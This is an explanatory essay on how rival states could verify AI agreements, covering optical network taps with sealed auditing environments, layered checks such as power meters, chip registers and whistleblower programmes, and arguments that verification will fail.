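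A would still want to see what the tap was sending, and a passive splitter makes this possible. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused so closely that some of the light in one leaks into the other, which produces two copies of the signal. An electronic copying device would worry both sides, since A might suspect it of storing the data and B might suspect it of altering the copy. A splitter has no transistors or software that could do either, and Cankaya expects inspectors to be able to examine it with a microscope. If they need to cut it open, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory without notice.

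Another risk for B is that A might send signals back along the fibres it uses to watch B's equipment, and so interfere with it. A's risk is that the link carrying B's instructions into the auditing environment could also carry secrets out. Both links need a data diode, a part that lets data travel in one direction only. Telecommunications companies already use optical isolators, which block light in one direction, to protect lasers from reflections. As further protection, Cankaya would give the sending end of the instruction link a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end a sensor but no laser. A could also put splitters on both sides of the diode to watch for light going the wrong way.

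A can compute every hash from its own copy of the traffic and compare the results with a copy of the tap's output. If the tap sent part of a customer's message in place of a hash, the two would not match, so A would detect the theft even if B had complete control of the tap. The check also places no burden on B, because A works from a copy and doesn't need to open or reprogram B's device.

Even if the hashes are correct, the light could carry a hidden message, for example in slight changes of wavelength or in the timing of the packets. Cankaya cites a calculation that timing alone could carry up to about 82,000 bits a second on a link of one gigabit a second, or roughly one bit per packet. To remove such messages, A converts the light into electronic form, which preserves only the data, and sends the data again with its own laser, in batches or at random times.

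A could still change the hashes on the way through, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to B's device, which compares it with the original. If they differ, B's device has to report the problem, but its normal route to B runs through A's equipment. The tap's signature would let B recognise an altered hash, and B would notice if hashes stopped arriving, but Cankaya still counts a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops these checks into a single unit, the Secure Gateway Device.

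These arrangements remove the need for a shared processor, but each side must still rely on processors it makes at home. This is realistic for the hashing circuit, which is simple, but harder for the receiver that turns light into bits, because it contains a complex signal processor. Cankaya concedes that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one state has to trust them. That conflicts with the goal of installing the system within weeks or months, unless B already has a secure supply. B could reduce the risk by using several taps with parts from different suppliers, since A would then have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

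Nobody knows whether both sides would accept the optical parts, either. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design with monitoring devices outside the chips and a separate checking cluster. The participants also discussed when to involve Chinese researchers, and found that China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese inspectors would accept.

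### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose a customer asks A's chatbot to summarise a shipping contract. The request enters one of the groups of chips over the frontend link, and the model writes a summary, which leaves over the same link. B's tap receives both the request and the summary in a stream that also contains other customers' requests, model files and administrators' sessions. The tap hashes this stream in slices without identifying what is in them, so one slice may hold the end of one answer and the beginning of another.

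A and B both store the hashes, and A checks them against its own copy of the traffic. B now has a commitment to whatever crossed the boundary, but cannot read it. A has to keep the plaintext (the readable original), which would grow by 864 terabytes a day at the full 80 gigabits a second. A could instead keep only what it needs to regenerate the stream exactly. Ordinary network software divides data into packets slightly differently each time, so A would need special software for this. Cankaya reports that researchers have made such software work across several machines.

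A also writes a manifest, its account of what the hashes cover. An entry might label hashes 70,001 to 70,012 as an answer to a customer and the next 500 as a file download. Without a manifest, B would have to demand long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file. A can write a public version that gives B only these general labels, and a private version that only the auditing environment receives. The private version can include the exact tokens and some of the model's intermediate numbers.

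The auditing environment compares the manifest with the traffic, so B does not have to trust the manifest. B should still sample every category, because if it examined only entries labelled as answers, A could label forbidden requests as file downloads.

Suppose B's random choice falls on hash 70,005. The audit then goes as follows:

1. B sends its challenge into the auditing environment through a data diode.
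2. A supplies the plaintext behind the relevant hashes, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the job.
3. At least three separate computer systems, each with its own trusted computing base, receive the same material. Each checks the plaintext against the hashes and reassembles the request and the answer.
4. Each system repeats the job with the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer.
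5. Each system checks whether the job followed the rules. It establishes whether the job was inference or training, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the content showed a forbidden use. An AI model might help to judge the content.
6. The systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. The verdict leaves through A's re-sending equipment, and both A and B receive it.

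If the systems find nothing wrong with the shipping contract, the verdict might consist only of the hashes that B challenged. If they find a violation, the verdict could list the hashes of the suspicious data. B would then know which records to ask about without having read them.

Three other outcomes end the audit early and lead to further action:

- A cannot produce the plaintext, or the plaintext does not match the hash. A has then failed the challenge outright.
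- The repeated job gives a different answer. A may have supplied false details, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the chips may have done something other than what A declared.
- The computer systems disagree. No verdict leaves, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

Cankaya leaves the form of the investigation open because it is partly a political question. The form matters a lot because either side can cause a disagreement on purpose. If A's system approved every job, A could block any verdict against itself. B would still learn that the systems had disagreed, but instead of evidence of a violation, it would have an argument about faulty equipment.

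B could abuse disagreements too. Its system reads A's confidential records and could signal one bit to B by deliberately returning a wrong result. If the agreement tolerated 20 such faults a year, B could learn the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about A's research or customers. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a maximum fault rate, but does not propose a figure.

### Inside the auditing environment

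The three systems would be small clusters inside A's data centre. A, B and a third party would each trust one of them. The clusters would have no connection to outside networks except the monitored optical links, and splitters would give all three the same inputs. They could be slow because they would examine only a small sample and have no customers waiting. Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough.

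The comparison protects A and B only if the systems do not share a weakness. If all three contained the same faulty component, one attack could make them all return the same wrong verdict. Cankaya therefore wants them to come from separate suppliers and to share as little code as possible. They must still produce identical verdicts, which is another reason to keep the verdicts short. A longer report would give the systems more ways to differ and B more room to hide a message in the wording.

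Repeating jobs from a leading AI model takes considerable computing power, and B may not be able to make chips that are fast enough. Cankaya's solution is to let B use a fast chip it does not trust, controlled by a small computer it does trust. The small computer gives the fast chip the model and the customer's request, but not the answer that A recorded, because a hidden function in the chip could simply repeat that answer. The chip can therefore match A's record only by doing the calculation. The small computer then compares the chip's result with A's answer.

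This arrangement lets B use ordinary AI chips, perhaps even the same type that A uses. It protects B from a false match but does not protect A from leaks, because the fast chip still handles A's model and A's customers' data. A therefore depends on the sealed room and on the check of everything that leaves it.

Leaks from the auditing environment are more serious than leaks from A's servers. If A could smuggle only a small amount of data past the taps, it would be too little for most secret projects. In the auditing environment, computers that B controls work directly on A's secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. An auditing environment of three racks is much easier to guard than an entire data centre, but having one at every site would mean guarding many rooms. A few shared environments would be easier to protect, but A would have to send its confidential data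 to them, which Cankaya wants to avoid.

Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. A system called CIVET analyses detector readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer, so that they learn nothing else about the weapon. CIVET relies on jointly developed software and simple hardware that both sides can inspect, so it supports a sealed analysis with a minimal verdict, but not replacing shared hardware with rival computers that check each other. For that, Cankaya points to aircraft, railways and spacecraft, where engineers already run the same calculation on several computers and compare the results. They do this mainly to catch accidental faults, whereas a hostile state would look for a fault that all the computers had in common.

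Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the auditing environment unnecessary. With this cryptographic method, which Cankaya presents as an alternative, A could prove that a job ran as declared without giving its data to any of B's computers. The proofs still require a lot of computation for large models, so Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they improve.

### The Glass Perimeter

*If you can't trust then verify*, a Canary Institute blog article that Cankaya reviewed in draft, presents a simpler version of the design called "Glass Perimeter", after the optical fibre that separates the two sides' electronics. It calls the prover the Operator, the verifier's tap the Hasher, and the verifier's computer in the auditing environment the Auditor. The Hasher can receive everything that leaves the building, but the Operator checks each message the Hasher sends before passing it on.

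The article describes one hash for each answer, which is easier to follow than Cankaya's slices of raw traffic. A footnote explains that the real design would not work this way, because a tap that could recognise where one answer ends and the next begins would need more complex circuits, which would be harder to trust.

The two designs also differ in when they involve the third party. In Cankaya's design, the third party's computer takes part in every audit. In the Glass Perimeter, only the Operator and the verifier run the audit, and a neutral computer might examine the data if they find an apparent violation. The article also suggests sending people to examine it. Bringing in the third party only for disputes would cost less and expose A's secrets to fewer outsiders. But if the first two computers disagreed, nobody would have an independent result until the third had repeated the work.

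The article also proposes uses short of a treaty. Rival AI companies could monitor each other this way, or a government agency could check that a company was following the rules without taking its trade secrets. These uses would be easier to arrange, and they could test the equipment before two hostile states had to rely on it.

According to the article, most of the remaining work is combining existing technologies at a reasonable cost and requires no fundamental breakthrough. That is a fair description of the splitters and the hashing, but it is less convincing for the problems Cankaya leaves open, some of which concern who controls the equipment.

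### What Cankaya leaves open

The two sides' electronics may exchange only light, but B's devices would still stand in A's building and need electricity. If they used A's supply, A could switch them off or disturb their power. Sharing a supply would also be a risk for A, because B's computers might send out A's secrets as hidden signals on the power lines. Cankaya asks how to power the taps and the auditing environment securely, but does not offer an answer.

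Installation is also difficult because B has to get its devices into A's building without A modifying them, and A has to be sure that B has installed nothing else. Someone also has to provide the device that turns A's records into light before a splitter sends them to the three auditing computers. Whoever controlled that device could feed the same false data to all three, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal it. The hashes would give some protection, since altered records would no longer match them, but they would not protect new software or instructions that entered by the same route.

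Cankaya has also not settled where the verifier would be. B's government is in another country, so the hashes sent to it and the challenges it sends back have to cross A's territory. A small station in or near A's data centre could act for B. The taps could also sign running summaries of all their hashes, so that B would notice if A removed any on the way. Both sides would have to guard the station and the cable as well as the cluster.

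Another uncertainty is how much of the outgoing traffic B can trace to declared jobs. B wants to trace almost all of it, because unexplained traffic could contain the results of a secret job. Much of the traffic on the frontend network has nothing to do with training or inference, and Cankaya asks engineers how feasible this requirement is. Incoming traffic is harder to control. *Part III* acknowledges that A could hide instructions for a secret job inside ordinary-looking requests, because the monitoring equipment cannot rewrite users' requests without degrading the service. The design aims to stop the results from leaving, so it offers less protection against a secret job whose results are very small.

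Training is harder to audit than inference, even at a single site. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that auditors repeating part of a training run would have to start from the last saved version of the model and might need the whole data centre. The article speculates that newer training methods could help. These methods divide the chips into islands that work separately and exchange results only occasionally, so an auditor might be able to repeat the work of one island. Each island's calculation would have to be exactly repeatable.

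If the islands were in different cities, B would also have to check the links between them. A reader asked whether the design would require banning training across several data centres, since A could divert data to an unmonitored cluster on the way. Cankaya replied that each site could count as an island whose incoming and outgoing traffic A must be able to explain. B would examine randomly chosen fibres, and A would not know in advance which ones. Cankaya acknowledged that the volume of data would be extreme and the links hard to secure, but expected future clusters to be so large that developers would probably not need to split a training run across sites. Until B can verify training directly, Cankaya would start by verifying inference and examine models after training.

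The design also does not help find hidden data centres, the last of the four subgoals. Another reader argued that the parties therefore need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design, considering it more a political problem than a technical one.

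## The case for many overlapping checks and physical inspection

Chip tracking, which Cankaya leaves out, is central to a third approach. Its supporters expect a determined state to defeat almost any single device, so they want an agreement to rest on several kinds of evidence, including what inspectors see and what employees report. Baker and colleagues explain that one strong check is not enough because a state that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way the verifier is least likely to catch. Suppose the verifier has a 95% chance of noticing false declarations or undeclared jobs on known chips, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The state will then build a hidden data centre, and better network taps in the known ones will not improve the verifier's chance of finding it.

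### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar checks that covers all four subgoals, so that one complete layer could in principle verify an agreement alone. They describe six:

1. Security features in AI chips. The chip reports on its own work, but current chips are probably too easy to break into. One expert told the team that researchers had broken every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
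2. Network taps. Separate devices record a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and B compares it with the declared work. Cankaya's taps sit at the boundary of a group of chips. The strongest version here would sit between individual chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around them. The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design also belongs in this layer, because it is separate from the AI chip.
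3. Analogue sensors. Instruments measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. B estimates how much computing took place and checks whether A's declarations account for it.
4. Whistleblower programmes. A's employees can report violations to B in confidence, under rules that A has accepted.
5. Interviews. B questions employees, who may reveal a violation by accident when their accounts don't match.
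6. National intelligence. B's agencies look for violations through informants, intercepted messages and hacking.

Fifteen weaker checks, including satellite images, financial audits and security cameras, would support these layers. Country A could get around each of them, but doing so might expose it in another way. For example, if it built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone at that company might reveal the project.

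### What a power meter can show

A power meter never handles A's data, so A should find it easier to accept than a tap. But Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip. Totals over longer periods do not carry this risk.

The simplest method treats chip time as a budget. Meters show how many hours the chips were active, and B calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs needed:

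chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches in practice. Baker and colleagues put it at around 50% for well-run training, but it varies widely between jobs, and B has to guess it. Suppose A used all 20,000 of its chips for declared jobs all month at 40% utilisation, while B assumed 50%. B would conclude that the jobs needed only 16,000 chips and suspect A of secretly using the other 4,000. If B assumed 40% and A had secretly reached 50%, A could finish the declared jobs on 16,000 chips and use 4,000 for something else without B's calculation showing a discrepancy. B could narrow the gap between assumed and actual utilisation by helping A's engineers reach the assumed figure, and A might pay for the help from the savings on running costs.

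B could also convert energy into operations:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P is the power the chips draw and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The difficulty lies in e, which changes with the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the age of the chip. B might learn only that the energy was enough for one amount of training or a different amount of inference, and A would then have to produce the results of one or the other.

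A third method is to compare the rise and fall of power use with the pattern B would expect from the declared job. However, A might be able to compress the job into fewer hours and imitate the expected pattern.

Suitable sensors may already exist, but methods for interpreting their readings still need research. Baker and colleagues think sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Sensors also cannot show that the declared jobs were real, so the verifying country would have to rerun samples of those jobs on computers it trusts.

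### Which failures are independent

Extra layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would have an 87.5% chance. If they all failed in the same circumstances, the chance would stay at 50%.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which is fair for many attacks. If A obtained a chipmaker's signing key, it could forge attestations, but that would not change the reading on a power meter. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. To defeat a device, A needs researchers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the effort. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that a change to an existing design normally needs several approvals and that many people in the company would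 know about it.

Other weaknesses affect several layers at once. B would analyse both the tap recordings and the sensor readings on trusted computers, so a flaw in those computers could disable both layers. The three layers that rely on people all weaken if A confines the violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. The technical layers can address hidden data centres only by tracking chips or by using hardware that refuses to run without permission. Such hardware helps only after B has found the factories that make the chips, and perhaps the older clusters that lack the feature. B therefore has fewer than six independent ways to find hidden data centres, the subgoal for which it may need them most.

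These judgements come from a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. The team collected proposed checks, looked for ways around them, and built the layers from the checks for which it could outline a plausible defence against every workaround it had identified. It mainly asked the specialists to point out errors and omissions or answer narrow technical questions, and it did not test the checks by having anyone attack a working system. Several security specialists noted that the scenario differed from those they usually study because the chip's designer, manufacturer, operator and user might all be conspiring under one government.

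### One data centre that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues, whose report the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in 2025, propose a more specific combination. They deliberately assume difficult conditions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do.
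- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

A system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

In this scheme, A keeps its ordinary data centres and adds verification hardware that only makes commitments to the data that passes between groups of chips or leaves the building. Inspectors from both sides check the equipment, and cameras and other sensors then monitor it for tampering. The added hardware does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could produce it together in an older type of factory. The confidential computing features of existing chips could make the commitments instead. A and B could also use both methods, so that A would have to defeat two unrelated systems to cheat.

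The analysis takes place in a separate data centre that A and B both inspect and guard, preferably in a neutral country. A encrypts its records and sends them there. Computers at the centre check the records against the commitments and then run B's tests, some of which B keeps secret so that A cannot prepare for them. A and B learn only the result. Each might reserve the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the building.

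If the result is unclear, a human assessor could read the records inside the facility and answer agreed questions with yes or no. Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so the agreement might ban the assessor from working for any state or major AI company for some years or, in an extreme case, require the assessor to live in isolation.

A neutral site divides the risk more evenly than Cankaya's on-site analysis, but A has to let its secrets leave the country. Harack and colleagues are not certain anyone can build such a site, because no publicly known security measures would reliably keep out the most capable states.

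They judge six kinds of agreement as follows:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge, for example about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing resources, for example AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
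| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits come from the risk of misuse that a state must accept when it shares knowledge or chips. Weapons score badly because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. The "yes" for data centres is the verdict that matters most for A and B, but it depends largely on the neutral site, which may prove impossible to build.

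### Inspectors in place of missing technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. For example, current chips aren't protected well enough to report their own location reliably, but inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leaves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the same work adds that inspectors could examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security, perhaps under rules like those of the START nuclear treaty.

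Counting chips does not show what they compute. To enforce a ban on large training runs, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might find A's cluster divided into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. Users' requests and the model's answers contain little data, so the slow link could carry them. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data, so the slow links would hold back training across groups. Inspectors could check the arrangement without seeing any of A's code. Harack and colleagues report analysis suggesting that such arrangements could make forbidden training about 100 times as expensive. The limit would not stop A from training a small model inside one group, and it would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

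B might also try to recognise training from outside by its power use and network activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to A's code would help, because B could then record what permitted jobs look like. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to defend against deliberate disguise.

Inspectors would probably threaten A's secrets less in a data centre than on a military base. Harack and colleagues point out that someone walking past the racks can see the layout, the hardware and the cables, but not the model. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A could reduce the risk further by keeping its AI chips away from military equipment.

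The number of chips is a bigger problem. The world already has millions of AI chips, and inspectors cannot repeatedly examine them all. They could inspect each site thoroughly at the start and then return for random checks, for repairs, or when B demanded a visit. A might suspect B of using such demands to see unrelated places. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign attack. Refusing a visit may therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than a treaty would imply by treating it as a violation.

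The proposals require different concessions from A. Scher and Thiergart's plan to count chips and slow the links between them requires repeated entry to A's buildings and some control over its cabling, but little or none of its data. The Oxford scheme adds devices to A's network and sends A's encrypted records abroad. Using all six layers that Baker and colleagues describe would also give B regular private contact with A's employees. Cankaya's design keeps the data in A's country, but A has to let B's computers process its secrets in a sealed room. A government that is used to arms inspections might find Scher and Thiergart's plan the easiest to accept, but B would also learn the least from it about what the chips are doing.

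### Data centres that nobody declared

Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about. A can show B any site it has declared, but it cannot easily show that no others exist. If the agreement only capped the number of chips each state could own, B's whole task would be to find any chips A had hidden, and it would not need to know what the chips computed.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, whereas there are many data centres and, as MIRI notes, many don't train AI. In Baker and colleagues' version, B would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Chips would carry hard-to-forge identifiers, and owners of small quantities might be exempt.

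Suppose the register lists a million chips in A's country, and A has moved 8,000 of them to a secret site. If B asks to see 300 registered chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, or about 91%. This calculation assumes that the register is complete. The register would omit chips that A's own factories made in secret, and chips that A bought before registration began unless B could trace them later. Harack and colleagues note that a country's known chip production uses up money and skilled workers that a secret factory would also need, so B could at least estimate how many chips the register omits. A could also report chips as destroyed and keep them, unless B's inspectors watched the destruction.

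Satellites can show a large data centre being built, and infrared images can show its heat. But A could build underground, disguise the site as another kind of facility, or divide the chips among many small buildings.

Electricity records could reveal a large, unexplained user of power. But the host government can alter the records or run the site on private generators. It also has a legitimate reason to refuse to share them, because a detailed map of the power grid would be useful to an attacker. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing A's account of its grid with B's own estimates inside a sealed computer that reports only whether they agree. Even then, B could design its questions to map the grid, and A could work out how much B already knew. They leave this as a research problem.

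National intelligence depends less on A's cooperation than any of the other sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But B may be unable to make what it learns public. If it published a photograph from inside A's secret site, for example, A could identify the person who took it. B can therefore use intelligence more easily to decide where to look than to prove a violation to other countries.

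A state that wants to hide a large cluster can therefore evade any one check, but it has to evade all of them at once. It must obtain unregistered chips, power and cool them without attracting attention, and keep the builders and suppliers quiet. Each step adds expense and increases the number of people who know about the cluster. None of these reports estimates how likely B would be to catch a government that did all of this competently, so the 20% in the opening example could be far too low or far too high.

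### Whistleblowers when the government is cheating

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Existing programmes have used rewards to bring people forward. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to people who had reported financial violations. But those people could rely on their government's protection, while A's employees would be reporting on their own government, which might be watching their homes and reading their messages.

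Baker and colleagues therefore propose a programme that does not depend on secret contact:

1. The agreement requires A to send relevant employees to an office that B guards, at regular intervals. Every visit lasts equally long, so A cannot tell who has reported something.
2. The employee reads A's declarations about his or her own work on a supervised computer. B's representative cannot see the screen, and neither can A's.
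3. The employee tells B whether the declarations are accurate. Someone who knows nothing of a violation may still notice a false record.
4. If B confirms a report independently, the employee may receive money or asylum.

A could send impostors, or leave out the people who know. B could check the visitors' identities against published research and social media, and ask them questions that only a real specialist could answer.

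Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Harack and colleagues think they have severe limits when the stakes are high, because A can keep witnesses away from B or employ only people it trusts. They would use such programmes alongside technical checks but not let an agreement depend on them. How well the programmes work depends largely on how many people the violation requires. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers, and A would struggle to vet them all, whereas misusing a data centre that B already knows about might take only a few loyal engineers.

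As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A country could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

### Smaller sites and better algorithms

Every search for hidden computing needs a minimum size below which the verifier does not look. If B inspected only sites with more than 5,000 chips, A could connect ten sites of 4,000 chips each and train a model on all 40,000. MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread their chips across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to cover fairly small sites too, which would mean many more visits and more intrusion into ordinary businesses.

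Dispersal harms chip tracking less, because the total number of missing chips stays the same. It may even help whistleblower programmes, since more sites need more staff. But if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of home computers, B could no longer rely on tracking or monitoring specialised chips. Baker and colleagues think only the layers that depend on people might still work.

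More efficient algorithms are harder to counter because they reduce the total number of chips a violation requires. Suppose they halved the computing needed for a given model every year. A secret project that needed 8,000 chips at the start would need 1,000 after three years. If A took those 1,000 from the same register of a million chips, B's 300 random checks would have only a 26% chance of revealing the loss. B would need about 2,400 checks to restore the 91% chance it had when 8,000 chips were missing. Faster chips would have a similar effect.

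Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could keep a particular AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while states prepare defences against what those systems can do. If states needed more time to prepare, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, but B would then have to verify those restrictions.

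## The case that verification will fail

All these designs assume that rival governments would accept monitoring and that it would catch enough cheating to matter. David Sacks, chair of President Trump's council of science advisers and former White House "AI czar", doubts both. On Fox News in September 2026, he contrasted an AI deal with China to Cold War deals with the Soviet Union: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

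Lack of trust is a weak objection by itself, because states that trusted each other would hardly need verification. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that for two decades American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that a workable pact would not require trust. Sacks's case therefore depends on the claim that the US can't verify.

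Sacks's other statements in 2026 were more about whether a deal is likely or necessary. He wrote that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement" and that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He had been more open in May, when he said that the US and China should explore their common interests but could achieve only limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

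Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The phrase describes a slowdown by only one side, which verification is supposed to prevent.

### Whether there is anything to inspect

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but the same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They think that neither inspections nor ceilings would work for the things states compete over, which are chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of the article.) Dodge and Hochberg also expect a treaty to bind only the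 United States, because American law would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. In their view, a treaty would also help China by slowing the United States, which is ahead.

The computing jobs that produce a phishing campaign and a legal brief leave different records, though inspectors could not tell the two jobs apart by looking at the model. Cankaya's design would sample those records and rerun the jobs. Inspectors can also count chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which would require it to track some of the same inputs. They admit that current controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.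 Such leaks would also weaken a treaty's chip register, although treaty inspectors could enter Chinese data centres and American export officials generally cannot.

The engineering claim that "we can't verify" could be tested by having the operator of a large cluster, with a government's help, try to hide a training run or a batch of phishing requests from the monitors. If the monitors caught such attempts about as often as their designers predict, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Nobody has yet run such a trial on a full-size cluster.

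Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are mostly about political will. The other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating it but did not impose consequences that would have stopped it. In the deterrence condition p × C > G, the chance of detection (p) was close to 1 and the cost of being caught (C) was close to zero, so better monitoring would not have deterred Germany. They add that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions kept the US from cheating in return. If that is right, the US has more reason than its rival to insist on inspections.

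McKeon and Panda, who both have experience in nuclear policy, think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI (*Trust, but P(verify)*, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. A working monitor would not protect an AI agreement from disputes like these. Perry World House nevertheless sees more room for agreements on AI in nuclear systems than in many other areas, because concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation.

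### How better monitoring could make a deal harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, offers a subtler argument. He accepts that large training runs are fairly visible, and he considers a modest agreement in which the US and China must declare any run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both can continue developing AI, but neither should be taken by surprise. Even here, Daley argues, solving one problem can worsen another:

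1. To check the size of a run, B asks for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the job. The same information could show B how quickly A can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.
2. A therefore restricts what it shares, which leaves B less certain that A is complying.
3. B analyses the remaining data with better AI. It detects more cheating, but it also infers more secrets. A series of routine reports might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, for example. A must also worry about what future AI could infer from data that B stores today, so it becomes still more reluctant to share.
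4. Opponents of the agreement in B's own country point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard. Meeting it requires more access, which returns both sides to the first step.

The first step draws on earlier arms control research, including *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Two properties of a technology matter: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely those uses are intertwined. Missile silos are distinctive and fixed in place. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international inspection system, though ordinary political disputes also contributed. AI clusters fall in between, because they are large and conspicuous but the same building may serve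 commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

Scher and Thiergart would make AI more like the silos by building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres. Researchers also hope to give B less to analyse. An article in Lawfare describes how A could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to B that the result was correct, while B saw only the result. If this worked at scale, B could demand a more thorough check without receiving more data, which would weaken the first and third steps.

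Daley replies that such methods limit only what their own output reveals. B's intelligence agencies could still combine that output with satellite images, power use and hiring records. He therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that the monitors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else and that A can check what they collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has proven that this can be done for a whole cluster against a state.

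An experiment could test this too, whatever the technical limits on leakage turn out to be. One team of analysts would receive everything the monitors released over a year, plus all the outside information a rival agency might have. A second team would receive only the outside information. If the first team could reconstruct no more of A's secrets than the second, even with the best available AI, the loop would be much weaker. The organisers would have to repeat the test as AI improved, and even then A could not be sure what future systems could reconstruct.

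### Three inspections or seven

The fourth step depends on how much doubt a government will accept. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have provided reassurance, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

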